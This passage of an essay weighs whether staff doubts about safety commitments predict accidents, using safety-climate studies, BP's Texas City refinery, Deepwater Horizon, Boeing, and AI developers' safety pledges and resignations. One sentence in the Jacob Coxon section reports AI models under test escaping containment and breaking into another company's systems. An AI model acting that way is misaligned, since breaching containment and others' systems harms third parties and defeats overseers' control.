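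Staff belief can also be more strongly correlated with the underlying risk than with injuries, because injury counts depend partly on chance. In this example, the plants average 4 injuries, and chance alone makes the count vary by about 2 from year to year. Only a fifth of the variation between plants reflects real differences in risk, so a correlation of −0.2 with the number of injuries implies one of about −0.45 with the risk itself. Beus and colleagues corrected their figures for unreliable questionnaires but not for unreliable injury counts, so their results probably understate how well staff can tell a dangerous workplace from a safe one.

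Luck also limits how well other measures predict accidents. Zohar and Polachek cite meta-analyses in which safety climate predicted safety performance and injuries at least as well as any other known indicator, including unguarded physical hazards.

### When a distrusted company looks safe

All these figures rely on recorded injuries. As noted earlier, workers hide more injuries where the safety climate is poor, so distrusted companies look safer than they are.

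Underreporting can hide a link between trust and injuries. Suppose one plant has 4 injuries per 100 workers and staff report three quarters of them. Another has 6 per 100, but its staff trust management less and report only half. Both plants record 3 per 100, so a researcher comparing them would find that trust made no difference to injuries, even though the true injury rate is 50% higher at the plant with less trust. If workers there reported only 40% of their injuries, it would record 2.4 per 100 and look safer than the other plant.

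Under-reporting of this kind weakens the correlation between safety climate and recorded injuries, and can even reverse its sign. So where researchers relied on company logs, the true link may be stronger than the published one. The bias can also go the other way when researchers ask workers about the climate and their own past injuries in the same questionnaire, because someone who is angry with the company may remember more injuries.

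Comparing injury figures before and after a change can also be misleading. If management at Dana's plant started thanking people for reporting, recorded injuries would probably go up at first. At Cooper and Phillips's packaging plant, reported accidents rose from 63 to 69 in the second stage of the programme before falling. The rise might have been chance, or staff might have started reporting things they had previously kept to themselves. Similarly, in the nursing study by Leroy and colleagues, described earlier, teams that found it easier to speak to the head nurse reported more errors.

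A low ratio of minor to serious injuries can be a sign that a plant is hiding some. Minor injuries normally far outnumber serious ones and are easier to hide, so a plant that records two amputations and three cuts in a year has probably missed a lot of cuts. An outsider can also survey workers anonymously about how many injuries they had and how many they reported, or compare the company's log with medical claims. Until someone has made these checks, very low injury figures at a plant whose staff distrust management are a reason to look more closely, because they could be either accurate or the result of concealment.

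### Fires, spills and releases

Fires and chemical releases are somewhat harder to hide than a sprained wrist, and closer to the accidents that most worry the public. In *Leading and lagging*, Payne, Bergman and colleagues (2010) studied them at a large international manufacturer, matching a survey of 7,728 employees at 62 sites to the company's records of process safety incidents in the year before and the year after. The sites shared the same top management and definitions of an incident.

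Employees rated 12 statements about process safety. The table shows how five of them correlated with two kinds of incident.

| Statement | Small fires or explosions, year before | Small fires or explosions, year after | Mid-level releases, year before | Mid-level releases, year after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine housekeeping is good | −0.40 | −0.44 | −0.28 | −0.42 |
| Problems are promptly corrected | −0.35 | −0.34 | −0.27 | −0.29 |
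| Systems prevent large backlogs | −0.23 | −0.17 | −0.29 | −0.25 |
| Operators can act, or shut down, if a safety device fails | −0.02 | −0.05 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Site management focuses on process safety in audits | −0.02 | −0.04 | −0.05 | −0.04 |

Staff opinion was about as closely related to the following year's incidents as to the previous year's. The studies of injuries found much the same. The best predictors were ordinary things employees could see for themselves. Payne and colleagues point out that the average worker may not know whether all the equipment is properly maintained but can easily see whether the site is tidy. A neglected floor may also be a sign that management is saving money on maintenance.

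The last two statements are closer to what a company would put in a published safety policy, and they predicted nothing. Payne and colleagues suggest that most sites were so good at letting operators act that there was too little variation to study. Their figures don't really support this, because ratings of the statement about letting operators act varied between sites as much as ratings of any other. Perhaps operators who said they could shut a unit down had never tried. Employees can check the housekeeping every day, but they may not find out whether they are really allowed to stop production until they need to.

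The results need some caution. The researchers calculated 288 correlations, of which 15 were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about 14. Chance is still an unlikely explanation, because all 15 were in the expected direction and 14 of them involved just two statements, the ones about housekeeping and prompt correction. However, Payne and colleagues do not report adjusting for site size. A big site has more equipment that can catch fire and may be harder to keep tidy, which could produce the same correlations.

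The worst incidents, such as those causing more than $150,000 of property damage, were too rare to analyse. So the study supports using staff opinion to predict smaller fires, explosions and spills, but it provides no direct evidence about the most severe ones. Small incidents may share causes with large ones, but they may also have little in common if, for example, a site keeps its work areas tidy every day but goes ten years without opening a vessel to inspect it.

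### What the randomised trial adds

The best evidence on cause comes from Zohar and Polachek's trial at a maker of metal structures, described earlier, which changed how supervisors talked about safety and speed. The trial assigned feedback to supervisors at random, so a history of accidents or a dangerous machine is unlikely to explain why their teams did better.

The supervisors received little instruction. At a meeting for all 26, the manufacturing manager introduced the project as a way to give safety more weight in daily conversations. He said it was meant to narrow the gap between the company's formal safety policy and what happened on the shop floor, which makes the project unusually relevant to whether staff can believe a policy. In the feedback sessions, students with about an hour's training explained each supervisor's chart and pointed out that workers may hear something different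 from what a supervisor means. The students gave the supervisors no advice on how to reach the targets they chose. At the second session, each supervisor could compare his new scores with his old ones and with the average of the other supervisors getting feedback.

As noted earlier, safety climate and the outside auditors' hazard scores improved clearly only in the teams whose supervisors got feedback. On a five-point scale, workers' own reports of safe behaviour rose in both groups, from 2.81 to 3.20 with feedback and from 2.75 to 2.93 without it.

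The comparison teams may have improved a little because researchers kept phoning them to ask about safety. Their supervisors had also attended the first meeting, and everyone worked at the same site and could talk to one another. If some of the benefit spread in this way, the effect of the feedback was larger than the trial measured.

So a change in what supervisors emphasise can improve both workers' opinion of safety and the conditions they work in, but this doesn't quite prove that the change in opinion improved the conditions. A supervisor who has just set himself a safety target may personally get a missing machine guard refitted. His workers would then think better of him, and auditors would score his area higher, without any worker changing his habits. Reported safe behaviour rose modestly while audit scores rose a lot, which is at least consistent with this explanation.

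To test the effect of belief itself, researchers would need to change what workers think while leaving their supervisors and equipment alone. They could do this honestly with sensors like the invented ones at Dana's plant. Suppose a company has installed sensors at 40 plants to replace some manual checks and hasn't explained this to staff. It could explain the change at 20 randomly chosen plants and wait three months before telling the rest. If workers at the first 20 reported more faults during those months than workers at the others, belief would be the most likely reason, since nothing else about the plants would have changed.

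Zohar and Polachek didn't measure injuries, and would have learned little from 364 workers if they had. At a rate of 4 injuries per 100 workers a year, a plant that size would have about 15. A trial would need nearly 18,000 workers for a year to have a good chance of detecting a 20% fall, and more if people in the same team face the same hazards. Only a very large employer, or several companies together, could run one. The researchers had also planned to return after a year to see whether the improvement had lasted, but had to cancel when the company changed owners.

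## What had staff said before major accidents?

Explosions that kill a dozen people are too rare for surveys of many sites to reveal much about them. The evidence comes from inquiries into single disasters, which can show in detail what staff had said, how much money was available and what managers did. But investigators study only sites where something has gone wrong, and everyone they interview knows the outcome. At an oil refinery in Texas and on a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, consultants happened to question the workforce shortly before the accident, so hindsight can't have affected the answers. At the aircraft maker Boeing, most of the evidence came later.

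### Texas City

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's Texas City refinery were restarting a processing unit when they overfilled a distillation tower. Flammable liquid escaped through a vent stack, and the vapour caught fire and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180.

BP's public goal was "no accidents, no harm to people, and no damage to the environment." After the Texas City explosion, BP set up the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), known as the Baker Panel after its chairman, former US Secretary of State James Baker. The panel quotes an outside expert who found that the goal wasn't widely known at the refinery. Only one of BP's 18 "Group values" covered health and safety, and none of its four "Brand values" did.

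The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) describes more than a decade of cuts at the Texas City refinery. Capital spending there fell by 84% between 1992 and 2000. After BP merged with Amoco, the refinery's previous owner, BP executives told the refineries in 1999 to cut fixed costs by 25%. The manager of one refinery thought this unsafe and refused to make the full cut. Texas City cut about 23%. The savings came partly from maintenance and inspection staff, training, fire drills and safety committee meetings.

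BP disputed that the cuts had made the refinery less safe. According to EHS Today's *CSB*, a spokesman argued that the company's own accident investigation hadn't named budget decisions as a root cause. But BP had concluded in a 2002 internal analysis that the refinery's equipment problems were "clearly linked" to lower maintenance spending. The Baker Panel didn't find enough evidence to decide whether BP had ever deliberately withheld money from safety to cut costs.

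Maintenance spending did rise by 33% in 2003 and 2004, but much of the increase paid for breakdowns and unplanned shutdowns. Employees who worked on the repairs would have known that management hadn't changed its priorities, though someone who saw only the total might have thought it had.

In late 2004 the refinery's top manager asked for the "brutal facts" about its safety culture. Consultants from the Telos Group surveyed 1,080 employees, interviewed 112 and reported in January 2005. They found "an exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents." They concluded that pressure for production, lack of time and understaffing were the main causes of accidents. They also concluded that managers rewarded production and staying within budget before anything else. They heard many stories of dangerous conditions that persisted after staff had pointed them out, because "the unit cannot come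 down now."

These doubts were mostly about resources and priorities, not the manager's sincerity. The consultants wrote that he had a strong commitment to safety, but that a lack of resources to deal with severe hazards undermined it.

He accepted the findings, and in February the refinery's managers presented them to two of BP's senior refining executives. By then, BP's refining leadership had asked for another 25% cut for 2005. He argued that it was too deep and got less than half of it restored. By his account, news of the cut hurt morale and weakened staff's belief that managers were sincere about changing the culture. That is only one manager's impression, but he was well placed to form it and had no obvious reason to make his own safety campaign look less convincing.

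On 17 March, six days before the explosion, he summarised the survey for all the refinery's supervisors. He also told them that safety performance so far that year might be the best ever, and that profit in 2004 had passed $1 billion, more than at any other BP refinery.

### Why good injury figures misled managers

Managers at Texas City judged safety mainly by the recordable injury rate, the number of injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers in a year. In July 2004 they reported their lowest rate ever to a visiting BP executive. The official rate leaves out deaths, so it didn't include a contractor who had died in a fall at the refinery that May.

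The figures were probably accurate for falls, cuts and similar injuries. The Baker Panel accepted that BP's attention to personal safety had worked. But wearing a harness and holding the handrail don't stop a pipe from corroding from the inside. In 2004 staff reported 48,000 observations under a programme that had them watch one another for unsafe behaviour, but the programme didn't normally cover equipment or other aspects of process safety.

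Managers also had process safety figures, which were getting worse. Leaks and other losses of containment rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. Over the same two years, the share of process safety tasks the refinery completed fell from 95% to 79%. The manager in charge of process safety noted that the decline came after the bonus formula stopped counting those tasks in 2003.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that cost measures made up half of the bonus at BP's Texas City refinery and safety made up 10%. In 2003 and 2004, the only safety measure was the injury rate, so everyone at the refinery had a small financial incentive to prevent injuries but also to leave them unreported. BP's investigators found no direct evidence that staff had deliberately hidden incidents. However, the refinery's business plan for 2005 included a warning that it was "not reporting all incidents in fear of consequences,"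 so underreporting may partly explain its record-low injury rate.

A neglected pipe may last for years, so a manager who puts off replacing it usually looks good. The Telos consultants reported that personal safety got more attention because it counted for or against managers "on their current watch," while the results of poor maintenance might not appear until someone else was in charge. Texas City had eight plant managers in six years, an average of nine months each. A manager who expected to leave that soon had little to gain from a repair that would prevent a fire years later.

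BP's executives considered stepping in at Texas City before the explosion, but one of them said they held back because injury rates had improved. Workers close to the equipment had a different danger in mind, and they complained to the consultants that managers were "too worried about seat belts."

### What staff at five refineries said afterwards

In 2006 the Baker Panel surveyed staff at all five of BP's American refineries. The table shows the share of operators (who run the equipment) and the share of their managers who responded critically to each of two survey statements.

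| Refinery | Operators who disagreed that management prioritised process safety "through actions and not just empty slogans" | Operations managers who disagreed | Operators who disagreed that pressure did not lead to cutting corners | Operations managers who disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toledo | 54% | 12% | 49% | 14% |
| Texas City | 29% | 6% | 35% | 16% |
| Carson | 17% | 0% | 19% | 15% |
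| Whiting | 16% | 4% | 28% | 7% |
| Cherry Point | 12% | 5% | 11% | 5% |

All five refineries had the same owner and the same published goal, yet operators at Toledo were more than four times as likely as those at Cherry Point to think the goal was only talk. Managers were more positive than operators at every refinery, as in the hospital surveys described earlier. At Toledo, one in eight operations managers had doubts, compared with more than half of the operators, so an executive who asked only those managers would have missed how common doubt was among operators.

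The wording of the statements affected the results too. At Cherry Point, 5% of maintenance technicians disagreed with the statement about empty slogans, but 41% agreed that process safety came second to production in their own work group. They may have trusted the refinery's managers more than their immediate bosses. Or some may have misread the second statement, since it was the only one of the panel's four main statements that a critic would agree with.

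The Texas City figures can't show how many people there had doubts before the explosion. By 2006 BP had promised more money and more staff, and the refinery's managers believed the culture was changing quickly. Operators may have been less doubtful than in 2004 because of the new spending, or more doubtful because 15 people had died.

### Deepwater Horizon

BP was leasing the Deepwater Horizon from Transocean to drill in the Gulf of Mexico when the rig exploded on 20 April 2010. Eleven of the crew died, and the well caused the worst oil spill in American history.

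Transocean had been worried about a series of serious accidents and near misses at its operations around the world. It hired Lloyd's Register, a risk management company, to study its safety culture, and had consultants assess the rigs' equipment. Lloyd's Register told Energy Voice that Transocean had commissioned the work "proactively." Its two inspectors visited the Deepwater Horizon from 12 to 16 March, five weeks before the explosion. They held focus groups and interviews with at least 40 Transocean workers, according to the law firm Parker Waichman.

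Ian Urbina's *Workers on Doomed Rig Voiced Concern About Safety* (2010), published in the New York Times, made the reports public. Many workers feared reprisals if they reported mistakes or other problems, and they often saw unsafe behaviour on the rig. Some said equipment was unreliable because the company put drilling ahead of planned maintenance. One said the nine-year-old rig had never been in dry dock, adding, "We can only work around so much."

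The inspectors also judged the rig relatively strong in many of the core aspects of safety management. Workers felt able to raise a concern if people on the rig could deal with it, but they feared raising problems that needed a decision from managers in Houston. So the crew apparently trusted their supervisors more than head office.

A separate equipment inspection report for Transocean, summarised by the Society of Environmental Journalists, supported the complaints about maintenance. It found that many key parts had not been fully inspected since 2000, although guidelines called for a full inspection every three to five years. They included parts of the blowout preventer, which is meant to seal a well in an emergency.

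Before the accident in the Gulf, inspectors had found a problem much like the crew's fear of reprisal elsewhere in the company. Britain's Health and Safety Executive inspected four of Transocean's North Sea rigs in 2009. *Culture of blame on Transocean rigs* (2010) reports that the inspectors praised the training and the way the company told staff about incidents, but described the culture as one of "discipline, blame and zero tolerance."

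Transocean's response to the answers is harder to judge. Five weeks was too short to put a rig in dry dock but long enough to stop drilling and test the blowout preventer. Commissioning the survey counts somewhat in the company's favour, but it cost far less than taking a rig out of service would have.

The survey also covered only Transocean's employees. BP had hired the rig, and 47 of the 126 people aboard on the day of the explosion worked for BP or other companies. If any of them had doubts about how the well was being drilled, the inspectors wouldn't have heard about it. The crew's complaints about maintenance don't prove that poor maintenance caused the blowout.

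### Boeing

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. After a congressional inquiry, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed engineers' faulty technical assumptions, management's lack of transparency and very weak oversight by the Federal Aviation Administration, according to its *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020). The committee, whose evidence included an internal Boeing survey, also found "undue pressure" on employees, according to Newser's *House Committee Report Blasts Boeing Over 737 Max* (2020).

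This kind of pressure is particularly dangerous at Boeing because the FAA lets some of the company's employees approve designs and production on the agency's behalf. An engineer in this position has to be willing to reject her employer's work, even though the company's managers decide her pay and may decide whether she keeps her job if there are layoffs.

Congress responded by ordering a review of Boeing's safety culture. The experts began in March 2023 and published their findings in February 2024 in the FAA's *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report*. They drew on more than 4,000 pages of company documents, seven surveys and over 250 interviews.

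Boeing had a public safety policy and had adopted a well-known model of safety culture in which people report problems and learn from them without unfair blame. The experts found a "disconnect" between senior management and the rest of the organisation. Staff, including some who approve designs for the FAA, doubted that Boeing's reporting systems would protect them from retaliation. Boeing had reorganised how the design approvers were managed to make them more independent, and the experts thought this had helped. But managers could still punish them for rejecting a design, through their salaries and the rankings that determine who is furloughed first.

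Some of the disconnect may have come from confusion rather than distrust. Boeing kept changing its safety procedures and training, and many employees couldn't tell its safety measures apart. Clearer training could clear up the confusion, but it wouldn't reassure employees whose managers could still lower their furlough rankings.

In September 2024 the FAA accepted all 53 of the experts' recommendations, 44 of which were for Boeing alone. The FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024) stated that the agency was tracking the completion of each one. The FAA would need to repeat the interviews and surveys to find out whether completing the recommendations had changed what staff believe.

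The experts' review is weak evidence of what staff thought before the crashes, because it started four years after the second one. The experts also acknowledged that serious quality problems with Boeing's products became public during their review and increased their concern. Their interviews will be more useful for judging what happens at Boeing next.

### How many worried workforces never have a disaster?

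Staff were worried before all three disasters, but how much this shows depends on how common worry is at dangerous workplaces. If staff are worried at 80% of them, the chance that three picked at random would all have worried staff is 0.8³, or 51%. If staff are worried at only 20%, the chance is under 1%. Even the second figure would exaggerate the evidence, because these cases were not picked at random and are well known partly because someone had given a warning.

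Staff worry can also be a real sign of danger even if most workplaces with worried staff go years without a disaster. Suppose staff are very worried at 200 of 1,000 refineries, and each of these has a 1% chance of a disaster each year, compared with 0.2% at the rest. The 200 refineries are five times as dangerous and would be expected to have just over half of the disasters. Yet after ten years, about 181 of them will have had none. Their managers will have seen a decade of alarming surveys without a disaster, and might understandably stop reading them.

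Official reports show that operators at Toledo were more doubtful in 2006 than those at Texas City, the refinery that had exploded. Toledo's doubts weren't just a reaction to that explosion, because outside consultants had already found in June 2004 that its culture put production ahead of safety. The consultants added that workers had grown more cynical from being told that safety came first when it didn't. Transocean's reviews raised safety concerns about several of its Gulf rigs other than the Deepwater Horizon. One of them, Development Driller II, later drilled a relief well to help stop the leak from the Deepwater Horizon's well.

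Other evidence suggests that the fear at Texas City was unusual. The Telos consultants had never seen such "intensity of worry" about a catastrophe among the people closest to the equipment. But this was only their impression, and companies that hire safety consultants may not be typical. The contractors' evidence is better because they worked at several refineries and chemical plants in the area and could compare them, which an employee who has spent twenty years at one plant can't do. The contractors' senior staff pointed out many hazards at Texas City that they said they wouldn't find at the other sites.

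These cases are useful for showing how a clear warning can reach the people in charge and still change very little, but they can't show how much a worried workforce raises the chance of a disaster.

### What hindsight adds, and what a survey beforehand can show

After the explosion, several people at Texas City told BP's investigators that safety hadn't seemed to be a priority compared with cost. Employees had told the Telos consultants much the same thing a few months before. The earlier statements are easier to interpret because the explosion couldn't have affected them. Someone who has just lost colleagues may remember his doubts as stronger than they were, and a manager may remember giving warnings that he never gave.

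A survey made before an accident also shows what warning signs managers could have seen at the time. The refinery's top manager had the Telos report two months before the explosion, and senior executives had seen its main findings about five weeks before it. Two months may have been too little time to repair a refinery, but in 2002 an internal study had already reported more than 80 releases of flammable oil products and gases in two years, and recommended spending another $235 million on maintenance.

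Even when a survey was done before an accident, hindsight can affect which findings people quote. The Times headline about the Deepwater Horizon mentioned a "doomed rig" whose workers had voiced concern. If the well had not blown out, Transocean could have quoted the same survey to say that the rig was relatively strong on safety. Anyone using such a survey should look at all of its findings and consider how a reader would have understood them when they first appeared.

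Some warnings were also less prophetic than they look. A week before the explosion, the business plan for Texas City warned that someone would probably be killed at the refinery in the next 12 to 18 months. But 23 workers had died there in the previous 30 years, an average of one every 16 months, so the refinery's history alone would have led to a similar forecast. Fatal accidents were less frequent than that average suggests, because some had killed more than one person, but the warning still mainly reflected how dangerous the refinery had always been. The safety manager's email of 20 February was more specific to that spring. He wrote that "we are on the verge of something bigger happening," though he didn't say where or how.

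Staff can also overlook the hazard that eventually kills people. In the five years before the explosion, operators at Texas City let the liquid in the distillation tower rise above the range of its gauge during more than three quarters of startups. In nearly half, it stayed there for over an hour. They didn't report this, and managers didn't check the computer records that would have revealed it. The operators had good reason to fear the refinery's equipment, but they had overfilled the tower so often without harm that they probably no longer thought it worth reporting.

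## What have staff at AI developers concluded from the resources given to safety?

Just as operators at BP's refineries could compare the company's safety goal with the state of its pipes, researchers at an AI developer often compare its safety commitments with the computing power, or compute, it gives them. They need compute because they can't test a safety method on a large model without specialised chips. In July 2023 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, publicly promised a share of its compute to safety research. Ten months later one of the two leaders of that research resigned and said his team had struggled to get enough compute.

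### What did OpenAI promise?

When OpenAI set up its Superalignment team to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people, it promised computing power for the work. The team's leaders, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, wrote in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that the company was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to aligning such systems, which means getting them to do what people intend.

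Leike told the podcast host Filan (2023), in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, that "secured to date" meant everything OpenAI could already use plus everything it had ordered, so new orders the following year wouldn't increase the amount promised. But the announcement left the timetable open. A source told Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that nobody explained to the team whether to expect 20% each year, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of it in the fourth.

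The table uses invented numbers to show how far apart these readings are. It assumes that the compute secured by July 2023 could do 100 units of work a year and that OpenAI's total then doubled every year.

| Reading | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the 2023 amount each year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| 5% of the 2023 amount each year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
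| Most of it in the last year | 1 | 1 | 2 | 16 | 20 |
| 20% of everything OpenAI has, as it grows | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 300 |

Researchers would get four times as much compute at 20% a year as at 5% a year. In the fourth year, 5 units would be only 0.6% of the company's compute.

Some people seem to have thought OpenAI promised what the last row shows, though it didn't. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Leike for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, told listeners that OpenAI would be giving "over 20% of their computational resources" to the project. The South China Morning Post described the pledge as 20% of the compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which could include chips the company hadn't yet ordered.

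It was also unclear which teams would get the compute. Leike told Wiblin that the compute was for solving the problem, "not necessarily for this particular team", since another team might take over a promising method and scale it up. OpenAI could therefore have given the Superalignment team very little and still kept its promise, as long as other teams spent the rest on the same problem.

OpenAI had honest reasons for some of this vagueness. Leike said the researchers didn't yet know how much compute they would need, and a rigid schedule might have encouraged them to waste it. But OpenAI could have promised them a minimum for each year, or promised to publish how much they had used. Either promise would have let employees check the pledge without guessing what it meant.

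At the time, Leike took the pledge as a sign that OpenAI was serious, and pointed out to Wiblin that nobody had forced the company to make it. He was applying the reasoning about costly decisions described earlier to spending that OpenAI had only announced. Publicly promising a specific amount does put some pressure on a company, because breaking the promise would be embarrassing. The pressure is weaker if the company can always say that most of the spending comes later.

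### What did the team get?

About six anonymous people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that the team never received anything close to the pledged 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. OpenAI reviewed compute budgets every quarter, and senior managers routinely refused the team's requests for extra chips between reviews. The team published some research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the compute shortage had held up its more ambitious ideas.

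These accounts don't quite prove that OpenAI broke its promise. At 5% a year, it would have had to provide about 4% of the 2023 amount by the time the team closed, and hardly any if most of the total was due towards the end.

The refused requests are harder to excuse, because Leike had told Filan he was fairly optimistic that the researchers could get more than the promised 20% if they needed it and had a good use for it. Instead, they couldn't get more even when they had far less than 20%. Managers may have thought the proposals were weak, or they may have refused other teams just as often. A log of every team's requests would show which, but OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

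Five of Kahn's sources said that the team's trouble getting compute got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board tried to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman. Sutskever, a board member, had voted to remove him. Altman returned within days, but Sutskever never came back to work, and the team lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its compute. Another source, however, said that the team had been short of compute from the beginning.

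If the five sources are right, OpenAI may have meant the promise in July and dropped it when the team lost its most powerful advocate. If the other source is right, OpenAI may never have budgeted for it. Either way, the team apparently needed someone important to ask for chips, because the public commitment wasn't enough to get them.

Leike resigned in May 2024, the same week as Sutskever, and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products." He had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities for some time before reaching a breaking point, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. OpenAI then told the 25 or so remaining members that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other parts of the company.

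OpenAI described this as integrating the group more deeply into its research. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, also replied to Leike publicly. They wrote that safety work had to keep up with the stakes of each new model, and that they were fine with delaying releases to meet their safety bar, according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit*. They emphasized testing the models OpenAI was building more than theories about controlling future ones.

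A sincere company could reasonably hold that position. But if OpenAI had decided that testing was a better use of its chips, it could have withdrawn the pledge and said how much compute testing would get. In the reply that Axios and Kahn describe, Altman and Brockman gave no figure for the pledge or for testing.

### Losing confidence in what a company will do later

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, left in April 2024. He wrote that he had lost confidence that the company "would behave responsibly around the time of AGI" (artificial general intelligence, a single AI system about as capable as a person). Unlike Leike, Kokotajlo was making a prediction, which a record of past budgets couldn't confirm or refute. Dana has the same kind of doubt. She accepts that her managers mean well today but doesn't expect them to stop the line when a big order is at stake.

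Kokotajlo said he had given up his OpenAI shares so that he could criticise the company, whose exit contracts made departing employees' equity depend on their silence. That suggests he was sincere, though he could still be wrong. Altman and Brockman's statement in May was a reply to Leike, but its promise to accept delays also addresses Kokotajlo's worry. Employees could test that promise only when OpenAI had a valuable model that wasn't ready.

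### Why did Anthropic drop its promise to pause?

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. In September 2023 Anthropic published a safety framework called the Responsible Scaling Policy. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic promised in it to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a new version that dropped this unconditional promise.

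Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high. Governments had also acted more slowly than it had hoped, and it thought some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company. It cited a report in which the research institute RAND judged that the highest of its own security standards was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

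The main argument, made in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), is that if one developer pauses while others carry on with weak safeguards, the least careful companies set the pace and the one that paused can no longer do useful safety research. The world could then be less safe than if nobody had paused. Anthropic added that this situation hadn't yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

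Whether the argument for carrying on is right depends on how much a pause would change what rivals do. Suppose that Anthropic's models add 1 percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe and a rival's add 4. A pause would remove Anthropic's point, so it would increase the total risk only if it raised the rival's contribution above 5 points. That could happen if, say, the rival had been copying Anthropic's safeguards. If Anthropic's models added 3 points instead, the rival's contribution would have to rise above 7. So the argument gets weaker as a company's own models get more dangerous, which is when a promise to pause would matter most.

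Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, thinks AI companies exaggerate the problem of competitors. In *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, a Reuters story of 29 September 2026 published in The Jerusalem Post, he accused them of "overplaying the extent to which this is a pure coordination problem." He thinks a company doing something very dangerous should simply slow down.

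Anthropic has replaced the old promise with a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as public targets rather than hard commitments, and with reports on its models' risks every three to six months. It has also made some commitments that apply only if it is confident that competitors are doing the same. All full-time employees get the roadmap, while the public gets a redacted version. Staff can therefore notice more easily than outsiders if Anthropic drops a goal because it turned out to be hard, which the company says it will try not to do. But they have to keep up with changes to the policy, since Anthropic had issued three more versions by 26 May.

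An employee could reasonably think either better or worse of Anthropic after the policy change. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that openly withdrawing a commitment shows more integrity than silently breaking it later. In a survey, employees might even rate Anthropic higher now on whether its words match its deeds, because it has promised less. But an employee who joined because of the promise to pause has learned that the company will reconsider a safety commitment when keeping it looks burdensome. Anthropic had met the requirements for its current models at what it called reasonable cost, and it changed the policy before the harder requirements applied.

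### What Mrinank Sharma wrote

Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic in the same month. He had worked there since 2023 and had led its Safeguards Research Team, where his work included defences against the use of AI for bioterrorism. In a letter to colleagues, which he also published, he described constant pressure on employees and wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions."

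He didn't accuse Anthropic of breaking a particular promise, so this may not be a judgment on the new framework. Futurism's *Doom and Gloom* called the letter "painfully devoid of specifics". Gizmodo reported that he wrote that the world was in peril from a whole series of connected crises, not just from AI. He left in the month the policy changed, but that is weak evidence that the two events were connected.

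His remark about values also fits more than one view of the company. He may have been describing a sincere company that gives way under commercial pressure, since people who never cared about safety wouldn't find it hard to act on safety values. Or he may have meant that its leaders talk about values without much intention of following them. His colleagues would need to know which decisions he had in mind to tell which he meant.

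### Jacob Coxon and the people who stayed

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". He told an interviewer that his decision was "mostly a gradual emotional thing" that eventually snapped. His worries had grown after incidents such as one in July, when AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped containment and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. He also said that the way AI might wipe out humanity sounded like science fiction but was "frighteningly real", according to TimesLIVE's *From hallucinating AI chatbots to wiping out humanity* (2026).

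Some of his colleagues agreed. "It's what we've all been saying," one wrote in a group chat, according to a New York Times report carried by The Irish Times. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that he saw a more than 10% chance that AI would kill everyone within ten years. Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that AI companies needed to slow down. Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind said he was worried that AI would kill us all.

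Hubinger, Steele and Kirsch still worked for the companies they were worrying about, so they had more to lose than Coxon. But someone can believe that AI is dangerous without believing that their employer is insincere. Hubinger could think that Anthropic keeps every promise it makes and still put the risk above 10%, because he thinks nobody knows how to control such systems or expects another company to build them first. His estimate alone doesn't show whether he trusts Anthropic's safety commitments.

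Coxon's complaint comes closer to judging the companies, since he thought they were developing models faster than they could control them. He mostly doubted that they had the means to make the models safe. If nobody yet knows how to do that, no safety budget would satisfy him, though a slower pace might.

Anthropic came closest to replying four days after his resignation, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that AI companies must slow how quickly they improve their models. Altman quickly agreed. He had told OpenAI's staff at a meeting that same week that the company was willing to slow down alongside rival developers, according to two people who were there.

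Both chief executives therefore conceded much of what Coxon had said. But each company planned to sell shares to the public within a year, which made it hard for either to act on it alone. Both also launched new models that month, so an employee who read the essay and then went back to work on the next launch could reasonably ask whether anything had slowed down.

### Rewards, reorganisations and shares

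Palisade Research, a nonprofit concerned with AI safety, recorded video statements from current and former researchers at AI developers and shared them with Reuters. Some said that AI developers celebrate the people who build new models more than those who urge caution. If so, new employees will learn that building models is better for their careers than urging caution, regardless of the company's safety framework.

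Companies may celebrate new models more than safety work partly because everyone can see a new model, whereas a researcher who prevents an accident has nothing to show. Pay and promotion would be better evidence of what a company values. If it promotes safety researchers as quickly as model builders with similar experience, it may value them more than its celebrations suggest.

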